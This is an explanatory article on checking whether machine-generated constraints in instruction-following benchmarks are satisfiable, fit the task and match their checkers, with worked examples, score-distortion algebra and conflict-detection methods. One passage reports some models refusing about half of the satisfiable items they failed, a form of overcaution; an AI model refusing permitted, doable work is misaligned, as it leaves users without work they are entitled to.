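# Checking that generated constraints in instruction-following benchmarks are satisfiable and consistent with the task

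## What generated constraints are and when one is valid

An instruction-following benchmark is a set of test cases that measures how reliably a large language model (LLM) meets explicit requirements while carrying out a task. Each case combines a task ("write an email to my landlord") with one or more constraints. A constraint is a single requirement on the output, such as a word limit, or on the actions that lead to it, such as a rule to ask before buying. Every constraint has a checker, which decides whether the model met it. Some checkers are short programs that count words or look for a phrase. If no program can check a requirement, such as a polite tone, the checker is a prompt to a second LLM, called an LLM judge.

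Benchmarks usually report two scores. The constraint-level score is the share of all constraints, across all cases, that the model met. The all-or-nothing score is the share of cases in which the model met every constraint, and it is usually much lower.

Neither figure means much unless the constraints can be met. When people wrote each constraint for its task, they mostly ensured this without thinking about it. Many constraints now come from language models and random sampling, and one that nobody has thought through may contradict another or require a tool that does not exist. The score then partly measures defects in the benchmark.

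### From IFEval to AgentIF

The format goes back to IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). IFEval has 541 prompts, which use 25 types of constraint that a simple program can verify, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. GPT-4 met 83.6% of the individual constraints, and every constraint in 76.9% of the prompts. The prompts were already partly machine-made. Zhou and colleagues added randomly chosen constraints to a base prompt, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and rephrase the rest, and then read and edited the results one by one, though some faulty prompts remained.

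Within two years, quite small models scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that models had overfitted to the 25 constraint types, and built IFBench to test this. It has 58 new types, such as "Maintain a 2:1 ratio of declarative to interrogative sentences", attached to 300 prompts from real chats. Human annotators checked that each constraint suited its prompt. Leading models at the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%. By November 2026, the top score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a public leaderboard, was 83.3%.

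IFEval and IFBench check only text. An agent is a language model that also acts, by calling tools such as a search function or a booking system, and its instructions tend to be long. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) collects 707 instructions from 50 agent applications, with an average of 11.9 constraints per instruction. Many of these constraints are types that IFEval lacks, such as tool constraints, which govern what the agent may call and with which arguments, and conditional constraints, which apply only when a given condition is met. No model followed more than 27.2% of the instructions completely, although the best met 59.8% of the individual constraints.

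### Why builders generate constraints

Annotators rewrote every user query in AgentIF and validated each of its 8,415 constraints by hand. Qi and colleagues list this labour among the benchmark's limitations because it makes a much larger set hard to build. Agents also need more than text to work on. Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026) write in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* that building a test for agents by hand requires domain expertise, scenario design, simulated tools and databases, and a specification of the right behaviour.

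*One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues that models quickly master any fixed set of challenges, and IFEval and IFBench support this claim. With a generator, the builder can adjust the difficulty instead. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, can raise the number of constraints or the number of conversational turns separately, which makes tasks harder without new annotation.

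A generated constraint is one that a language model wrote or a program sampled, rather than one a person wrote for the task. Xu and colleagues use a program that samples constraints from a bank, fills in the keywords and counts, and passes them to a language model that works them into the conversation. *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 200 tool-use cases, has a language model write the constraints. The model goes through a list of constraint types, selects each with a probability of one half, and adds a constraint of each selected type to the case. The finished cases have seven types on average. Repeated expansion of this sort can produce many items, such as the 9,106 in *MulDimIF* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025). *MANTRA* (2026) derives 285 agent tasks, with their checks, from procedural manuals that can run to more than 50 pages.

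When constraints are generated, no author considers the task and the constraint together. Koren and colleagues call this missing check the implicit quality control of manual curation. Some benchmark builders restore it by adding human review after generation. For CCTU, graduate students reviewed and revised each case until two in a row found nothing wrong with it. This is practical for 200 cases but becomes less so as the number grows, and builders generate constraints because they want large numbers of cases.

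### The parts of an item

One test case, with everything needed to run and score it, is an item. It has five parts:

I = (q, s₀, T, C, V)

Here q is the request, s₀ the starting data, T the set of tools, C = {c₁, …, cₖ} the constraints, and V = {v₀, v₁, …, vₖ} the checkers, with v₀ for the request itself and one more for each constraint. The request, the starting data and the tools, together with any events that can occur during the run, make up the scenario. As the agent works it leaves a trace, the ordered record of its tool calls and their arguments. Each checker reads the trace t (and the final response, where there is one) and returns 1 or 0. The agent passes the item only if

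v₀(t) · v₁(t) · … · vₖ(t) = 1

so a single zero, deserved or not, sinks the whole item.

Published definitions differ slightly. *TOBench* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds a professional role and domain rules to the request, and uses the same product of ones and zeros. In *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, v₀ compares the final state of a database with the only correct one and checks that the agent's messages contain the necessary information.

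An invented item shows the parts at work. The request is to book the cheapest flight from Lisbon to Oslo. The starting data are a list of flights with their fares, and nothing in the scenario ever cancels a flight. The agent has three tools: `search_flights`, which returns flights and fares; `book_flight`, which takes a flight and a passenger but has no argument for payment; and `ask_user`, the only channel to the user. A generator has added five constraints:

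- (a) Ask the user before booking.
- (b) Finish without contacting the user.
- (c) Pay with a travel voucher.
- (d) If the flight is cancelled, notify the user.
- (e) Search at most twice. (The checker accepts only traces with exactly one search.)

Each reads like something a customer or an employer might reasonably want, and yet every one of them is party to a defect.

### Five conditions of validity

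Two more symbols make the conditions exact. Following Jia and colleagues, let S(c) be the satisfaction set of a constraint: all the traces that obey it as worded. S(q) is likewise the set of traces that fulfil the request. And let R be the set of traces that an agent can actually produce with the tools T from the starting data s₀. An item is valid when:

1. The constraints are jointly satisfiable, meaning that at least one trace meets all of them at once: S(c₁) ∩ … ∩ S(cₖ) is not empty.
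2. Each constraint fits the scenario and is not vacuous. It bears on the task, and meeting it takes some effort.
3. The tools permit compliance: R contains a trace that obeys the constraints.
4. Wording and checker ask for the same thing: vⱼ(t) = 1 exactly when t belongs to S(cⱼ).
5. An agent can still complete the request with every constraint in force: R ∩ S(q) ∩ S(c₁) ∩ … ∩ S(cₖ) is not empty. An item with this property is feasible.

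Feasibility implies joint satisfiability and adequate tools, but it is useful to treat them as separate conditions because their failures need different repairs. A contradiction requires dropping a constraint, while a missing tool requires adding an argument.

**Contradiction.** Constraints (a) and (b) cannot both hold, since asking the user is contacting the user. They form a minimal conflicting set, because removing either one resolves the conflict. This assumes the stricter reading of (a), which the flight item uses, that the trace must contain a question followed by a booking. If (a) only forbids booking without a question, an agent that does nothing satisfies both constraints. Zhou and colleagues give a limit of five paragraphs combined with fewer than 20 words as an example of a clash. Strictly speaking, that pair is satisfiable, since five paragraphs of three words come to 15 words,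 though it is hard to imagine a reasonable essay that short.

**Poor fit and vacuity.** Constraint (d) is vacuous because no flight is ever cancelled, so its condition never arises. A checker that returns 1 in such cases gives every agent an unearned point. Qi and colleagues avoid this by leaving untriggered conditions out of the score. A constraint can also be vacuous because agents comply by default. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Answer in proper English", which most models do unasked when they reply in English. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about coding agents, since an agent that obeys a rule may have done so without being told. Poor fit is a cruder fault. For example, a demand for a Python function definition, also from *SEQUOR*, is irrelevant to a question about gardening.

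**Missing tools.** No trace satisfies (c), because `book_flight` has no argument for choosing a means of payment. The same wording would be fine if the tool had one, so compliance depends on the tool set as much as on the text. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) makes solvable tasks infeasible by removing the tools that every successful run used, while leaving the request unchanged.

**Mismatched checker.** An agent that searches twice, perhaps to compare two dates, obeys (e) but fails its check because the checker is stricter than the wording. A checker can also be laxer than the wording and let violations pass. Even a very small mismatch can matter. Zhou and colleagues describe a checker that looks for the closing line "P.S. I do like the cake" and rejects a response that has the line in bold, because the formatting marks break the match.

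In a **blocked request**, the constraints agree with one another and can be followed with the available tools, but following them prevents the task from being done. The flight item would be an example on the lenient reading of (a), because the only way to satisfy both (a) and (b) would be to book nothing. Ye and colleagues screened CCTU for such cases, for example a limit of one round of interaction on a question that needs several dependent look-ups. Other cases are borderline. Pyatkin and colleagues mention a tiramisu recipe in which no word may occur twice. Such a text could be written, but people could disagree about whether it was still a recipe.

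*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two requirements for any test of agents, and the five conditions apply them to constraints. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability under test. Contradictions, missing tools and blocked requests violate this requirement because they make capable agents fail, as do vacuous constraints because they let incapable agents pass. Outcome validity means that a positive verdict indicates success, which isn't guaranteed when a checker doesn't match the constraint's wording. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found flaws of task validity in seven and flaws of outcome validity in seven.

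### Impossible and merely difficult

An item is impossible if no trace in R fulfils the request and all the constraints. It is difficult if such traces exist but agents seldom find them. Every agent may score zero on either kind, so scores can't always distinguish them, but a benchmark builder wants to delete impossible items and keep difficult ones.

A low score is weak evidence that an item is defective, because the item may be possible but hard. Unlike impossibility, difficulty also depends on who attempts the item, and it can fall over time. IFBench scores rose from under 50% to 83.3% in little more than a year. In TOBench, the best model completed 41% of the tasks and the human benchmark was 94%, so most of the tasks the models failed were possible. Xu and colleagues kept a task only if a strong model had met every constraint in at least one of eight attempts, yet the best of the 14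 models they then tested passed only 48.4% of the tasks with program-checked constraints.

One recorded success, called a witness run, proves that an item is possible, provided the checkers are correct. Failed attempts, however many there are, don't prove that an item is impossible, because the next attempt might succeed. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their filter removed some tasks because the constraints conflicted with the topic, and others because they were too hard for the model that tried them. Proving that an item is impossible requires an argument about all the traces in R, such as that `book_flight` has no payment argument and no other tool takes payments.

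Some builders need that argument because they make items impossible on purpose, to see whether an agent will recognise this and stop. *HERA* (2026) pairs a feasible and an infeasible version of each task. To establish infeasibility, it identifies what prevents completion, then checks whether some other permitted route could still satisfy the request. It does not accept a model's failure as proof.

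## How invalid constraints distort a measured score

Some defects lower an agent's score, and others raise it by giving unearned points. The size of the error depends on the share of defective items, the number of constraints per item, and whether the score is all-or-nothing or constraint-level. Most of this can be worked out with simple algebra.

### Impossible and vacuous items

Let p be a model's true ability, meaning the share of valid items it passes. If a share u of the benchmark is impossible and the checkers work properly, the model fails all of that share and passes p of the rest:

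reported score = (1 − u)p

With u = 0.2, a model with a true ability of 0.9 scores 0.72, and one with a true ability of 0.8 scores 0.64. No model can score above 0.8, and the gap between these two shrinks from 10 points to 8.

Vacuous items push the other way. If every model passes a share v of the items without effort, then

reported score = v + (1 − v)p

With v = 0.2, the same two models score 0.92 and 0.84. The gap is again 8 points, and a model that can do nothing scores 0.2.

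Vacuous and impossible items shrink the gap between the two models equally, but only impossible items change the ratio of their failure rates. The true failure rates are 10% and 20%, so the weaker model fails twice as often. Vacuous items lower the rates to 8% and 16%, which preserves this ratio. Impossible items raise them to 28% and 36%, which makes the stronger model look only modestly better. This matters more as models approach the top of the scale.

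A smaller gap is also harder to distinguish from chance. If a fifth of the items are impossible, someone who has only the two published percentages needs about 2.7 times as many items to tell these models apart with the same confidence. Someone who has item-by-item results needs about 1.25 times as many, because items that both models fail don't affect the comparison.

When a benchmark has both defects, the reported score is v + (1 − u − v)p. With u and v both at 0.2, the models score 0.74 and 0.68, and the gap between them shrinks to 6 points. A model with p = 0.5 still scores 0.5 because the two errors cancel, so a plausible average is not evidence that the items are sound.

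Invalid constraints affect the all-or-nothing score and the constraint-level score differently. A contradictory pair makes an item impossible to pass under all-or-nothing scoring, but a model can still get constraint-level credit for the other constraints and one of the pair. If 20% of ten-constraint items contain one such pair, the ceiling is 80% for the all-or-nothing score and 98% for the constraint-level score. A vacuous constraint adds a free point to the constraint-level count, and in the all-or-nothing score it turns an item with k constraints into one with k − 1. A model that meets each of five constraints with a probability of 0.9, independently, passes 59% of items, or 66% if one of the five is vacuous.

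### More constraints, more conflicts

So far u has been a fixed number. In a benchmark that varies the number of constraints, u grows with it, because k constraints form k(k − 1)/2 pairs and any pair may conflict. If each pair conflicts with probability c, independently of the others, the share of items without a conflicting pair is

(1 − c)^(k(k − 1)/2)

The table uses c = 1%, which would require a fairly careful generator. The last two columns are for a model that meets each satisfiable constraint 95% of the time, again independently.

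| Constraints per item | Pairs | Items free of pairwise conflict | Model's all-or-nothing score on those items | Model's all-or-nothing score on all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| 3 | 3 | 97% | 86% | 83% |
| 10 | 45 | 64% | 60% | 38% |
| 20 | 190 | 15% | 36% | 5% |

A flawless model's score would fall from 97% at three constraints to 15% at twenty. The generator alone can therefore produce a falling curve, and the fall can be steep because the third constraint adds two new pairs of constraints that could conflict, while the twentieth adds nineteen.

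The independence assumption is false in real generators, where conflicts tend to cluster around a few demanding constraint types. For example, in a pool of 100 types, "reply only in JSON" might conflict with 50 others, with no other conflicts in the pool. About 1% of all pairs then conflict, as in the table. But an item with 20 constraints has an 80% chance of not including the JSON type, so about 80% of such items are free of conflict, instead of the 15% predicted under independence. The formula can also overestimate the share of conflict-free items, because it counts only conflicts between pairs. A response can satisfy any two of "exactly 50 words", "exactly six sentences" and "at least ten words per sentence", but not all three, because six sentences of ten words need at least 60 words.

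Computer scientists ran into the same difficulty decades ago with random constraint satisfaction problems, puzzles in which a program must give each variable a value without breaking any of a set of randomly drawn rules. They wanted to study the phase transition, the threshold around which such puzzles switch from mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable. *Consistency and Random Constraint Satisfaction Models* (2011) reports that the four classical generators, over most of their settings, produced puzzles with small local flaws that made them trivially unsatisfiable, which ruled out any phase transition. According to *A Simple Model to Generate Hard Satisfiable Instances*, the flaws appeared as the number of variables grew, so they would not have shown up in small puzzles.

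### A test case: the phase-transition study

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) has since applied the term to language models' success, which collapses as constraints accumulate. To interpret that collapse, we need to know whether the items stayed satisfiable at every number of constraints, k.

The study has 4,527 items. For each one, a program picks one to twelve of 36 constraint types, fills in their parameters from fixed ranges (a word-count target is always between 40 and 60), shuffles the constraints and attaches them to a request such as a short essay on renewable energy. Programs check every constraint, with no LLM judge. The study tested fifteen models, for a total of 369,753 individual checks.

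The constraint-level score declined gradually, close to 72% × 0.922^(k − 1), reaching about 41% with eight constraints. The all-or-nothing score fell from 70.7% with one constraint to 5.7% with eight and 1.4% with twelve. The best model, GPT-5.5, dropped below 50% at seven constraints, and twelve of the fifteen models dropped below 50% at three or fewer. Failures on different constraints in the same response were almost uncorrelated (mean correlation 0.067). Vasileva therefore attributes the fall in the all-or-nothing score to separate misses adding up rather than to particular constraints interfering with one another.

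Was joint satisfiability ensured? Mostly, but not completely. Before an item enters the set, a compatibility checker tests the drawn combination against a list of rules: 21 pairs that it always blocks, and 14 checks that depend on the parameters, for example whether the word limit leaves room for the required sentences. If the combination fails, the program draws another. The share of rejected draws shows how badly an unfiltered benchmark would have done. It also follows the pair formula remarkably well, with a conflict rate of 6% per pair:

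| Constraints per item | Draws rejected by the checker | Predicted by 1 − 0.94^(k(k − 1)/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32% | 31% |
| 6 | 61% | 60% |
| 8 | 82% | 82% |
| 10 | 94% | 94% |
| 12 | 98% | 98% |

If the draws rejected by the filter were impossible to satisfy, a flawless model would have scored about 2% at twelve constraints without the filter, and the generator would have caused most of the "phase transition".

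But the filter catches only the conflicts on its list, and the study has no witness run for each item to catch the others. One of the 36 types requires a sentence that gives the word count as a numeral ("42", not "forty-two"), and another bans all digits. No response can satisfy both, yet the published list does not block the pair. It also omits a pair that Vasileva elsewhere proves contradictory for any response of two or more sentences: each sentence must begin with the last word of the one before, and no word may occur twice. The list also contains rules for a "valid JSON" type that is not among the 36, so it may describe an earlier version of the checker.

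The item counts support the same conclusion. Vasileva deliberately wrote 57 impossible items to see which constraint a model would drop, but the results cover 444 impossible items. Most likely, the other 387 passed the compatibility checker and Vasileva reclassified them later. That would be nearly 9% of the items meant to be satisfiable. Judging by the number of checks, these 387 items average about nine constraints each, and a checker based on a list of rules would probably miss more conflicts in large sets.

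Vasileva left the 444 items out of the main scores, so only the impossible items that remain can distort them. When k constraints are drawn at random from the 36 types, the chance that a given pair appears together is k(k − 1)/(36 × 35), which is 0.5% at three constraints, 3% at seven and 10% at twelve. A few unblocked pairs therefore barely affect the finding that most models fall below 50% by three constraints. They make the scores at high constraint counts less certain, but those scores are close to zero anyway.

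The constraint-level score is better evidence of a real decline. If every twelve-constraint item contained one contradictory pair, a model could still meet eleven of the twelve constraints, or 92%. The actual average at twelve constraints was 29%. Such contradictions cannot explain a drop of that size unless they also cause models to fail the other constraints in the item.

Other features of the test may account for some of it. Most models had a limit of 4,096 output tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and models that reason at length can use this up before they finish answering. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its limit to 16,384. In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped below 50% at five constraints instead of three when only the limit was raised. Some checkers were also faulty. In a sample of failures on an ordering puzzle, about 27%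 were correct answers in a list format that the checker could not read.

### Falling scores on items that can be solved

A cleaner test is to keep only items that some model has solved. Xu and colleagues did this for ComplexIF, and the average pass rate over 14 models still fell from 33.4% for tasks with one constraint to 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. Each added constraint reduced the pass rate by about two fifths. Contradictions cannot be the reason, because some model had already solved each task when the builders selected it. At the 6% conflict rate that fits Vasileva's generator, contradictions would have made 17% of the three-constraint items in an unfiltered set unsolvable, which is noticeable but much smaller than the fall that Xu and colleagues measured.

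If anything, the filter makes the decline look smaller than it is. It also removes hard tasks, and it removes more of them at three constraints, so the three-constraint tasks that remain are relatively easy. The constraint-level score stayed between 33% and 40% and did not fall as constraints were added. Models missed individual constraints about as often as before, but they had more chances to miss one.

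If models missed each constraint independently, scores would fall slightly more steeply as constraints were added. Every model scored above this prediction, by about 3 points at two constraints and 6 at three. Xu and colleagues' explanation is that some tasks make all of their constraints hard to meet, so failures cluster on those tasks. On 36% of the tasks, all 14 models failed.

*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) used another way to keep constraints compatible. The researchers reduced IFEval's 25 constraint types to 15, identified which of these conflict, and had a program combine only compatible ones, up to ten at a time, while keeping the underlying task the same. The share of constraints GPT-4o met fell from 94% with one constraint to 85% with ten, and the share of responses that met every constraint fell from 94% to 21%. If GPT-4o met each of ten constraints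 independently 85% of the time, it would meet all ten 0.85^10, or about 20%, of the time, so ordinary misses on individual constraints are enough to explain the result.

Two constraints that can be satisfied together may still make each other harder to follow. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) calls an impossible pair a hard conflict and a difficult but possible pair, such as writing at least 300 words without repeating any, a soft conflict. Elder and colleagues excluded hard conflicts from their benchmark by rule. To measure soft conflicts, they tested a model on each pair of an item's constraints separately, counted how often it missed at least one of the two, added up the counts over the pairs and divided by the number of constraints. The average conflict score rose from 0.24 with two constraints to 2.03 with ten, and they conclude that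 inherent conflict explains part of the decline in scores.

The score reflects the difficulty of individual constraints as well as conflict between them, so it is weaker evidence of conflict than it seems. It grows with the number of constraints, k, because larger sets have more pairs per constraint, with nine times as many in a set of ten as in a set of two. Divided by k − 1, the score is between 0.22 and 0.24 at every set size, so the typical pair is no more troublesome in a large set than in a small one. A value of 0.23 can also arise without any conflict. The model tested, Llama-3.3-70B, followed 88% of constraints when it had two. A model that misses each constraint independently 12% of the time will miss at least one of a pair 23% of the time (1 − 0.88²).

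Tension can be severe in particular cases. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, cites a result from the coding half of Harada and colleagues' study. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept every line of code within 79 characters in 97% of cases when this was the only style rule, but in 2% of cases when five other rules also applied. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rate fell from 99% to 20%. All six rules were compatible. Data like these cannot show how much of the drop comes from the models' limits and how much from a harder joint task, because every rule that acts on a shared text narrows the responses that the other rules allow.

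Kutomanov proposes a test in which this cannot happen. The model receives a text without meaning and a list of rules, each of which replaces one particular word with another. Every rule governs only its own places in the text, so the set of correct responses is simply the product of the sets that the separate rules allow:

S = S(c₁) × … × S(cₖ)

In the word-replacement test, no rule can contradict another or make it harder to satisfy, yet GPT-4o mini still got worse as rules were added. It could handle about 37 rules with 95% of the replacements correct, but only about half as many when every word in the text needed replacing. Conflicting rules therefore very probably don't explain all of the decline in other benchmarks. The drawback of this design is that replacing words in a meaningless text has little in common with tasks such as booking a flight.

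### When the ranking changes

Under the formulas above, defects do not change the ranking of the models, because they alter every model's score by the same increasing linear function. The ranking can change when a defective item gives different models different results, which happens easily when a checker covers only one side of a contradiction.

Suppose that 10 of a benchmark's 100 items each contain two contradictory rules, and that the checker for these items tests only the later rule. Model A solves 72 of the 90 valid items. On the contradictory items it always follows the later rule, perhaps treating it as an update, so it gains ten points and scores 82. Model B solves 76 of the valid items but follows the earlier rule on the contradictory ones, so it scores 76. Model A therefore scores six points higher despite solving fewer valid items. If both models keep solving valid items at these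 rates, A scores higher than B once contradictory items make up more than about 4% of the benchmark.

Model C has the same ability as B, but when an item contains a contradiction, it reports the contradiction, asks which rule should apply, and stops. In most real settings, that would be the best behaviour of the three. The table compares the scores, assuming that every item has two constraints and that a model that fails a valid item misses one of them.

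| | Valid items solved (of 90) | All-or-nothing, later rule checked | All-or-nothing, both rules checked | Constraint-level, later rule checked | Constraint-level, both rules checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, follows the later rule | 72 | 82% | 72% | 90.5% | 86% |
| B, follows the earlier rule | 76 | 76% | 76% | 87.4% | 88% |
| C, reports the contradiction | 76 | 76% | 76% | 87.4% | 83% |

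Checking both rules restores the correct order of A and B on either score. The all-or-nothing score then gives every agent zero on the contradictory items, which treats them equally. The constraint-level score gives A and B half marks for silently breaking one of the rules and gives C zero, which puts C last. The usual advantage of the constraint-level score is that a contradiction makes an agent fail only one constraint, but this benefits only agents that attempt the task despite the contradiction.

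How often rankings flip in practice depends on whether models drop different rules. In Vasileva's deliberately impossible items, models mostly dropped the same one. When a required word contained a forbidden letter, all 15 models included the word in 73% to 100% of cases and obeyed the letter ban in at most 7%. A checker that tested only for the required word would raise every model's score by a similar amount and leave the ranking largely unchanged. However, these items set different kinds of constraint against each other, so they provide little evidence about how models choose between an earlier rule and a later one that contradicts it.

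Models differ much more in how often they refuse. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the supposedly satisfiable items they failed, whereas the Llama models and Grok 4.1 refused fewer than 1%. Those refusals were mistakes if the items were satisfiable, but if some were not, the GPT models lost points for correctly refusing them. A benchmark can reward a model for noticing a contradiction only if its builder knows where the contradictions are, and a generator that produces them by accident doesn't record them. *ConInstruct* (2025) deliberately plants exactly one known conflict in each of 864 instructions and tests whether models detect and resolve it.

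## Finding constraints that contradict one another

A benchmark builder can prevent contradictions while sampling the constraints or check for them once the item is complete. Prevention takes less effort and can be fully automated, but it covers only conflicts that someone anticipated.

### Drawing compatible constraints

The simplest precaution is to sort a fixed list of permitted constraint types into categories (a taxonomy) and take at most one constraint from each category. This avoids many conflicts without any need to detect them, because constraints on the same aspect of a response, such as "all capitals" and "all lowercase", are the most likely to clash. *SEIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule in a training method where one language model writes increasingly hard instructions and another learns to follow them. For constraints that a program can check, the first model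 must pick three types from different categories, out of 24 types in five categories.

This excludes 47 of the 276 possible pairs of types, but some of the other 229 still conflict. For example, the writer may combine JSON output with a ban on commas, because the first is a formatting constraint and the second is a language constraint, but a JSON object with two fields needs a comma. The taxonomy for constraints that no program can check even includes a type called "contradictory constraints", such as a five-character quotation of 1,000 words. A later filter has to remove such items.

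For MulDimIF, Ye and colleagues added constraints from a taxonomy in steps and checked each instruction after every addition. A program picks one of four categories (content, format, language or length) that the instruction does not yet have, and GPT-4o is prompted to add one or two constraints from it without contradicting the existing ones. Using a second prompt, GPT-4o checks the list for conflicts, explaining its reasoning before it concludes, and checks that the question states every constraint. If either check fails, the researchers discard the instruction. Otherwise the cycle repeats until all four categories are present. Checking at each step makes conflicts easier to find, because any new conflict must involve a constraint from the latest addition. Six annotators then spent four weeks reviewing the 9,106 items and their checkers, and kept an item only when two of them agreed that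 it had no errors.

The published examples include a pair of constraints that may contradict each other. Several items require a capital letter at the start of each word and also a lowercase keyword, such as "branded fares". In a sample answer to a similar item, the keyword "submission" appears only as "Submission". A response can satisfy both constraints if the checker ignores case, but not if it looks for the exact string.

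In *Instructions are all you need*, a study of self-supervised training, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o add constraints to 3,000 seed instructions, using a taxonomy of 23 constraint types that a program can check and 25 other types. They then made a series of versions of each instruction, starting with one constraint and adding one at a time, up to five. The number of instructions falls from 2,806 with one constraint to 2,619 with five, but these counts are not enough to determine how much of the loss comes from conflicts. The series was meant to make training easier, but it would also help identify which constraints conflict. If the first four constraints can be satisfied together but the first five cannot, the fifth belongs to every minimal conflicting set among the five.

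A list of forbidden constraint pairs is more precise than a rule about categories, but it contains only the conflicts its author thought of, which is why Vasileva's compatibility checker missed some. A list can also block too much. For example, a required keyword conflicts with a banned letter only if the keyword contains that letter, so a list that always forbids this combination discards valid items.

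A less obvious problem with redrawing until a set passes is that types with many conflicts almost disappear from the larger sets. In the earlier pool of 100 types, where "reply only in JSON" conflicts with 50 others, fewer than one in a million of the twenty-constraint draws that include the JSON type would pass. The benchmark would then hardly test JSON at that size, and scores at different numbers of constraints would cover different mixes of types.

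The alternative is to drop the conflicting constraint and keep the rest. *ImpRIF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) first has a language model give a yes-or-no judgment on whether each constraint, taken alone, is free of internal contradictions and bad grammar. Another prompt gives a model a batch of constraints and asks it to select a set number of them that don't logically contradict one another. If no such selection exists, the model must return the largest compatible subset and explain its choice. This wastes less than redrawing, though it too favours constraints that rarely conflict with others. An item planned with five constraints may also end up with four, so the builder should group results by the number actually used.

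The selection is only as reliable as the model's judgement, and ImpRIF's constraints are hard to judge because they express numbers indirectly, through facts. In one item, the number of sentences must differ by at most one from the number of Galilean moons of Jupiter. There are four such moons, so another constraint requiring six sentences would contradict this one, but the model could detect that only if it knew the number of moons.

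Some contradictions can stay in a benchmark. In some of ImpRIF's multi-turn dialogues, the user adds constraints as the conversation goes on, and newer ones take priority, so a clash between an old and a new constraint is part of the test. For these dialogues, the benchmark builder should check only the constraints still in force at each turn.

### Why testing pairs is not enough

Suppose that an item requires at most 100 words, five paragraphs, and at least 30 words per paragraph. Any two of these are compatible:

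| Constraints | A response that meets them |
|---|---|
| At most 100 words; five paragraphs | Five paragraphs of 20 words |
| At most 100 words; at least 30 words per paragraph | Three paragraphs of 30 words |
| Five paragraphs; at least 30 words per paragraph | Five paragraphs of 30 words |
| All three | None, since 5 × 30 = 150 |

A check of every pair would therefore pass this item, because the three constraints form a minimal conflicting set. Testing triples as well, as SEQUOR does, would catch it, but a conflict can involve more than three constraints. The number also depends on how one divides the text into constraints. In one *ConInstruct* example, an email must have exactly five paragraphs of at least 80 words each and at most 300 words in total. *ConInstruct* classes this as a conflict between two constraints, but the first sets both the number of paragraphs and their minimum length,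 so it could be counted as two.

Testing every combination of constraints becomes impractical as their number grows. Ten constraints have 45 pairs, 120 triples and 1,013 subsets of two or more. Twenty have 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 1,048,555 such subsets.

Fortunately, a builder who only wants to know whether the item is sound needs one test. A response that meets all the constraints also meets every smaller selection of them, so if the full set passes, so does everything inside it. Smaller sets matter only when the full set fails and the builder wants to know what to repair. A simple procedure finds a minimal conflicting set:

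1. Take one constraint out and test the rest.
2. If the rest still conflict, leave that constraint out for good. If they are now compatible, put it back.
3. Repeat until every constraint has had its turn.

The constraints that remain form a minimal conflicting set, and finding it takes only k further tests for k constraints. An item may contain several such sets, so the full set of constraints needs another test after the repair.

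These methods need a reliable judge, because errors accumulate over repeated judgments. If its errors are independent, a judge that is right 80% of the time gets all ten steps of the procedure right only 11% of the time. Under the same assumption, a judge with a 5% false-alarm rate per pair would raise at least one false alarm on 90% of sound ten-constraint items in pairwise testing.

### Proof by counting

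Contradictions between constraints on quantities can be proved. For example, no response can meet both "more than ten sentences" and "fewer than eight words". The first constraint requires at least 11 sentences, and the second allows at most 7 words. Every sentence contains at least one word, and no word belongs to two sentences, so a response with 11 sentences has at least 11 words.

The same reasoning gives a general rule. If a response must have at least s parts of at least m words each, and at most w words in total, the constraints are contradictory whenever

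s × m > w

This rule shows that the constraints in the five-paragraph example contradict each other, since 150 is more than 100. It also works for other units. One of ConInstruct's conflicts asks for five paragraphs of at least five sentences each, which requires at least 25 sentences, but allows at most 20 overall. A short program can apply the rule to every item without a language model.

The proof depends on what counts as a sentence. A checker that counts each full stop as the end of a sentence would find eleven sentences in a row of eleven dots, which contains no words. An item that passes the counting test may still have other conflicts, because the test ignores which words are used. A logic solver can combine this arithmetic with other kinds of rules, but someone must first translate the constraints into formulas.

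If the limit in the example were fewer than twelve words, eleven one-word sentences would satisfy both constraints. The text would be ridiculous, but the constraints would not contradict each other. A program can easily distinguish constraints like these from contradictory ones, but language models often have trouble doing so.

### Telling an LLM judge what counts

Most generators rely on an LLM judge because it can check constraints that no one has turned into formulas. Without specific instructions, the judge may reject an item merely because it looks hard, which removes the cases most useful for telling strong models apart. Ren and colleagues wrote the prompt for SEIF's judge, the Filter, to prevent this. The prompt counts only a provable logical contradiction as a conflict, so tight word limits, dense content and clumsy writing are not grounds for rejection. If any output could meet every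 constraint, the Filter must pass the instruction. To reject it, the Filter must name the constraints that exclude each other and explain why. If its analysis shows only that the task is difficult, it must change its verdict to a pass.

The prompt lists five kinds of conflict:

- **Attribute:** one property must have two incompatible values, such as a text all in lowercase that includes an uppercase word.
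- **Structure or format:** the required forms cannot coexist, such as one sentence and three paragraphs.
- **Language:** for example, a text entirely in Chinese and in lowercase English.
- **Exact phrase:** the text must contain a fixed phrase, but another rule changes its capitals, symbols or format.
- **Quantity or source:** the response must list items that the input does not contain, without outside knowledge or new entities.

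Under the fourth criterion, MulDimIF's lowercase keywords in a text with capitalised words would count as a conflict. In the prompt's worked examples, a lowercase text whose second paragraph begins with "Agreement" is contradictory, but the following requirements for a book review are not: at most 100 words, three plot points and their effects, the development of two characters, and a fixed opening and ending.

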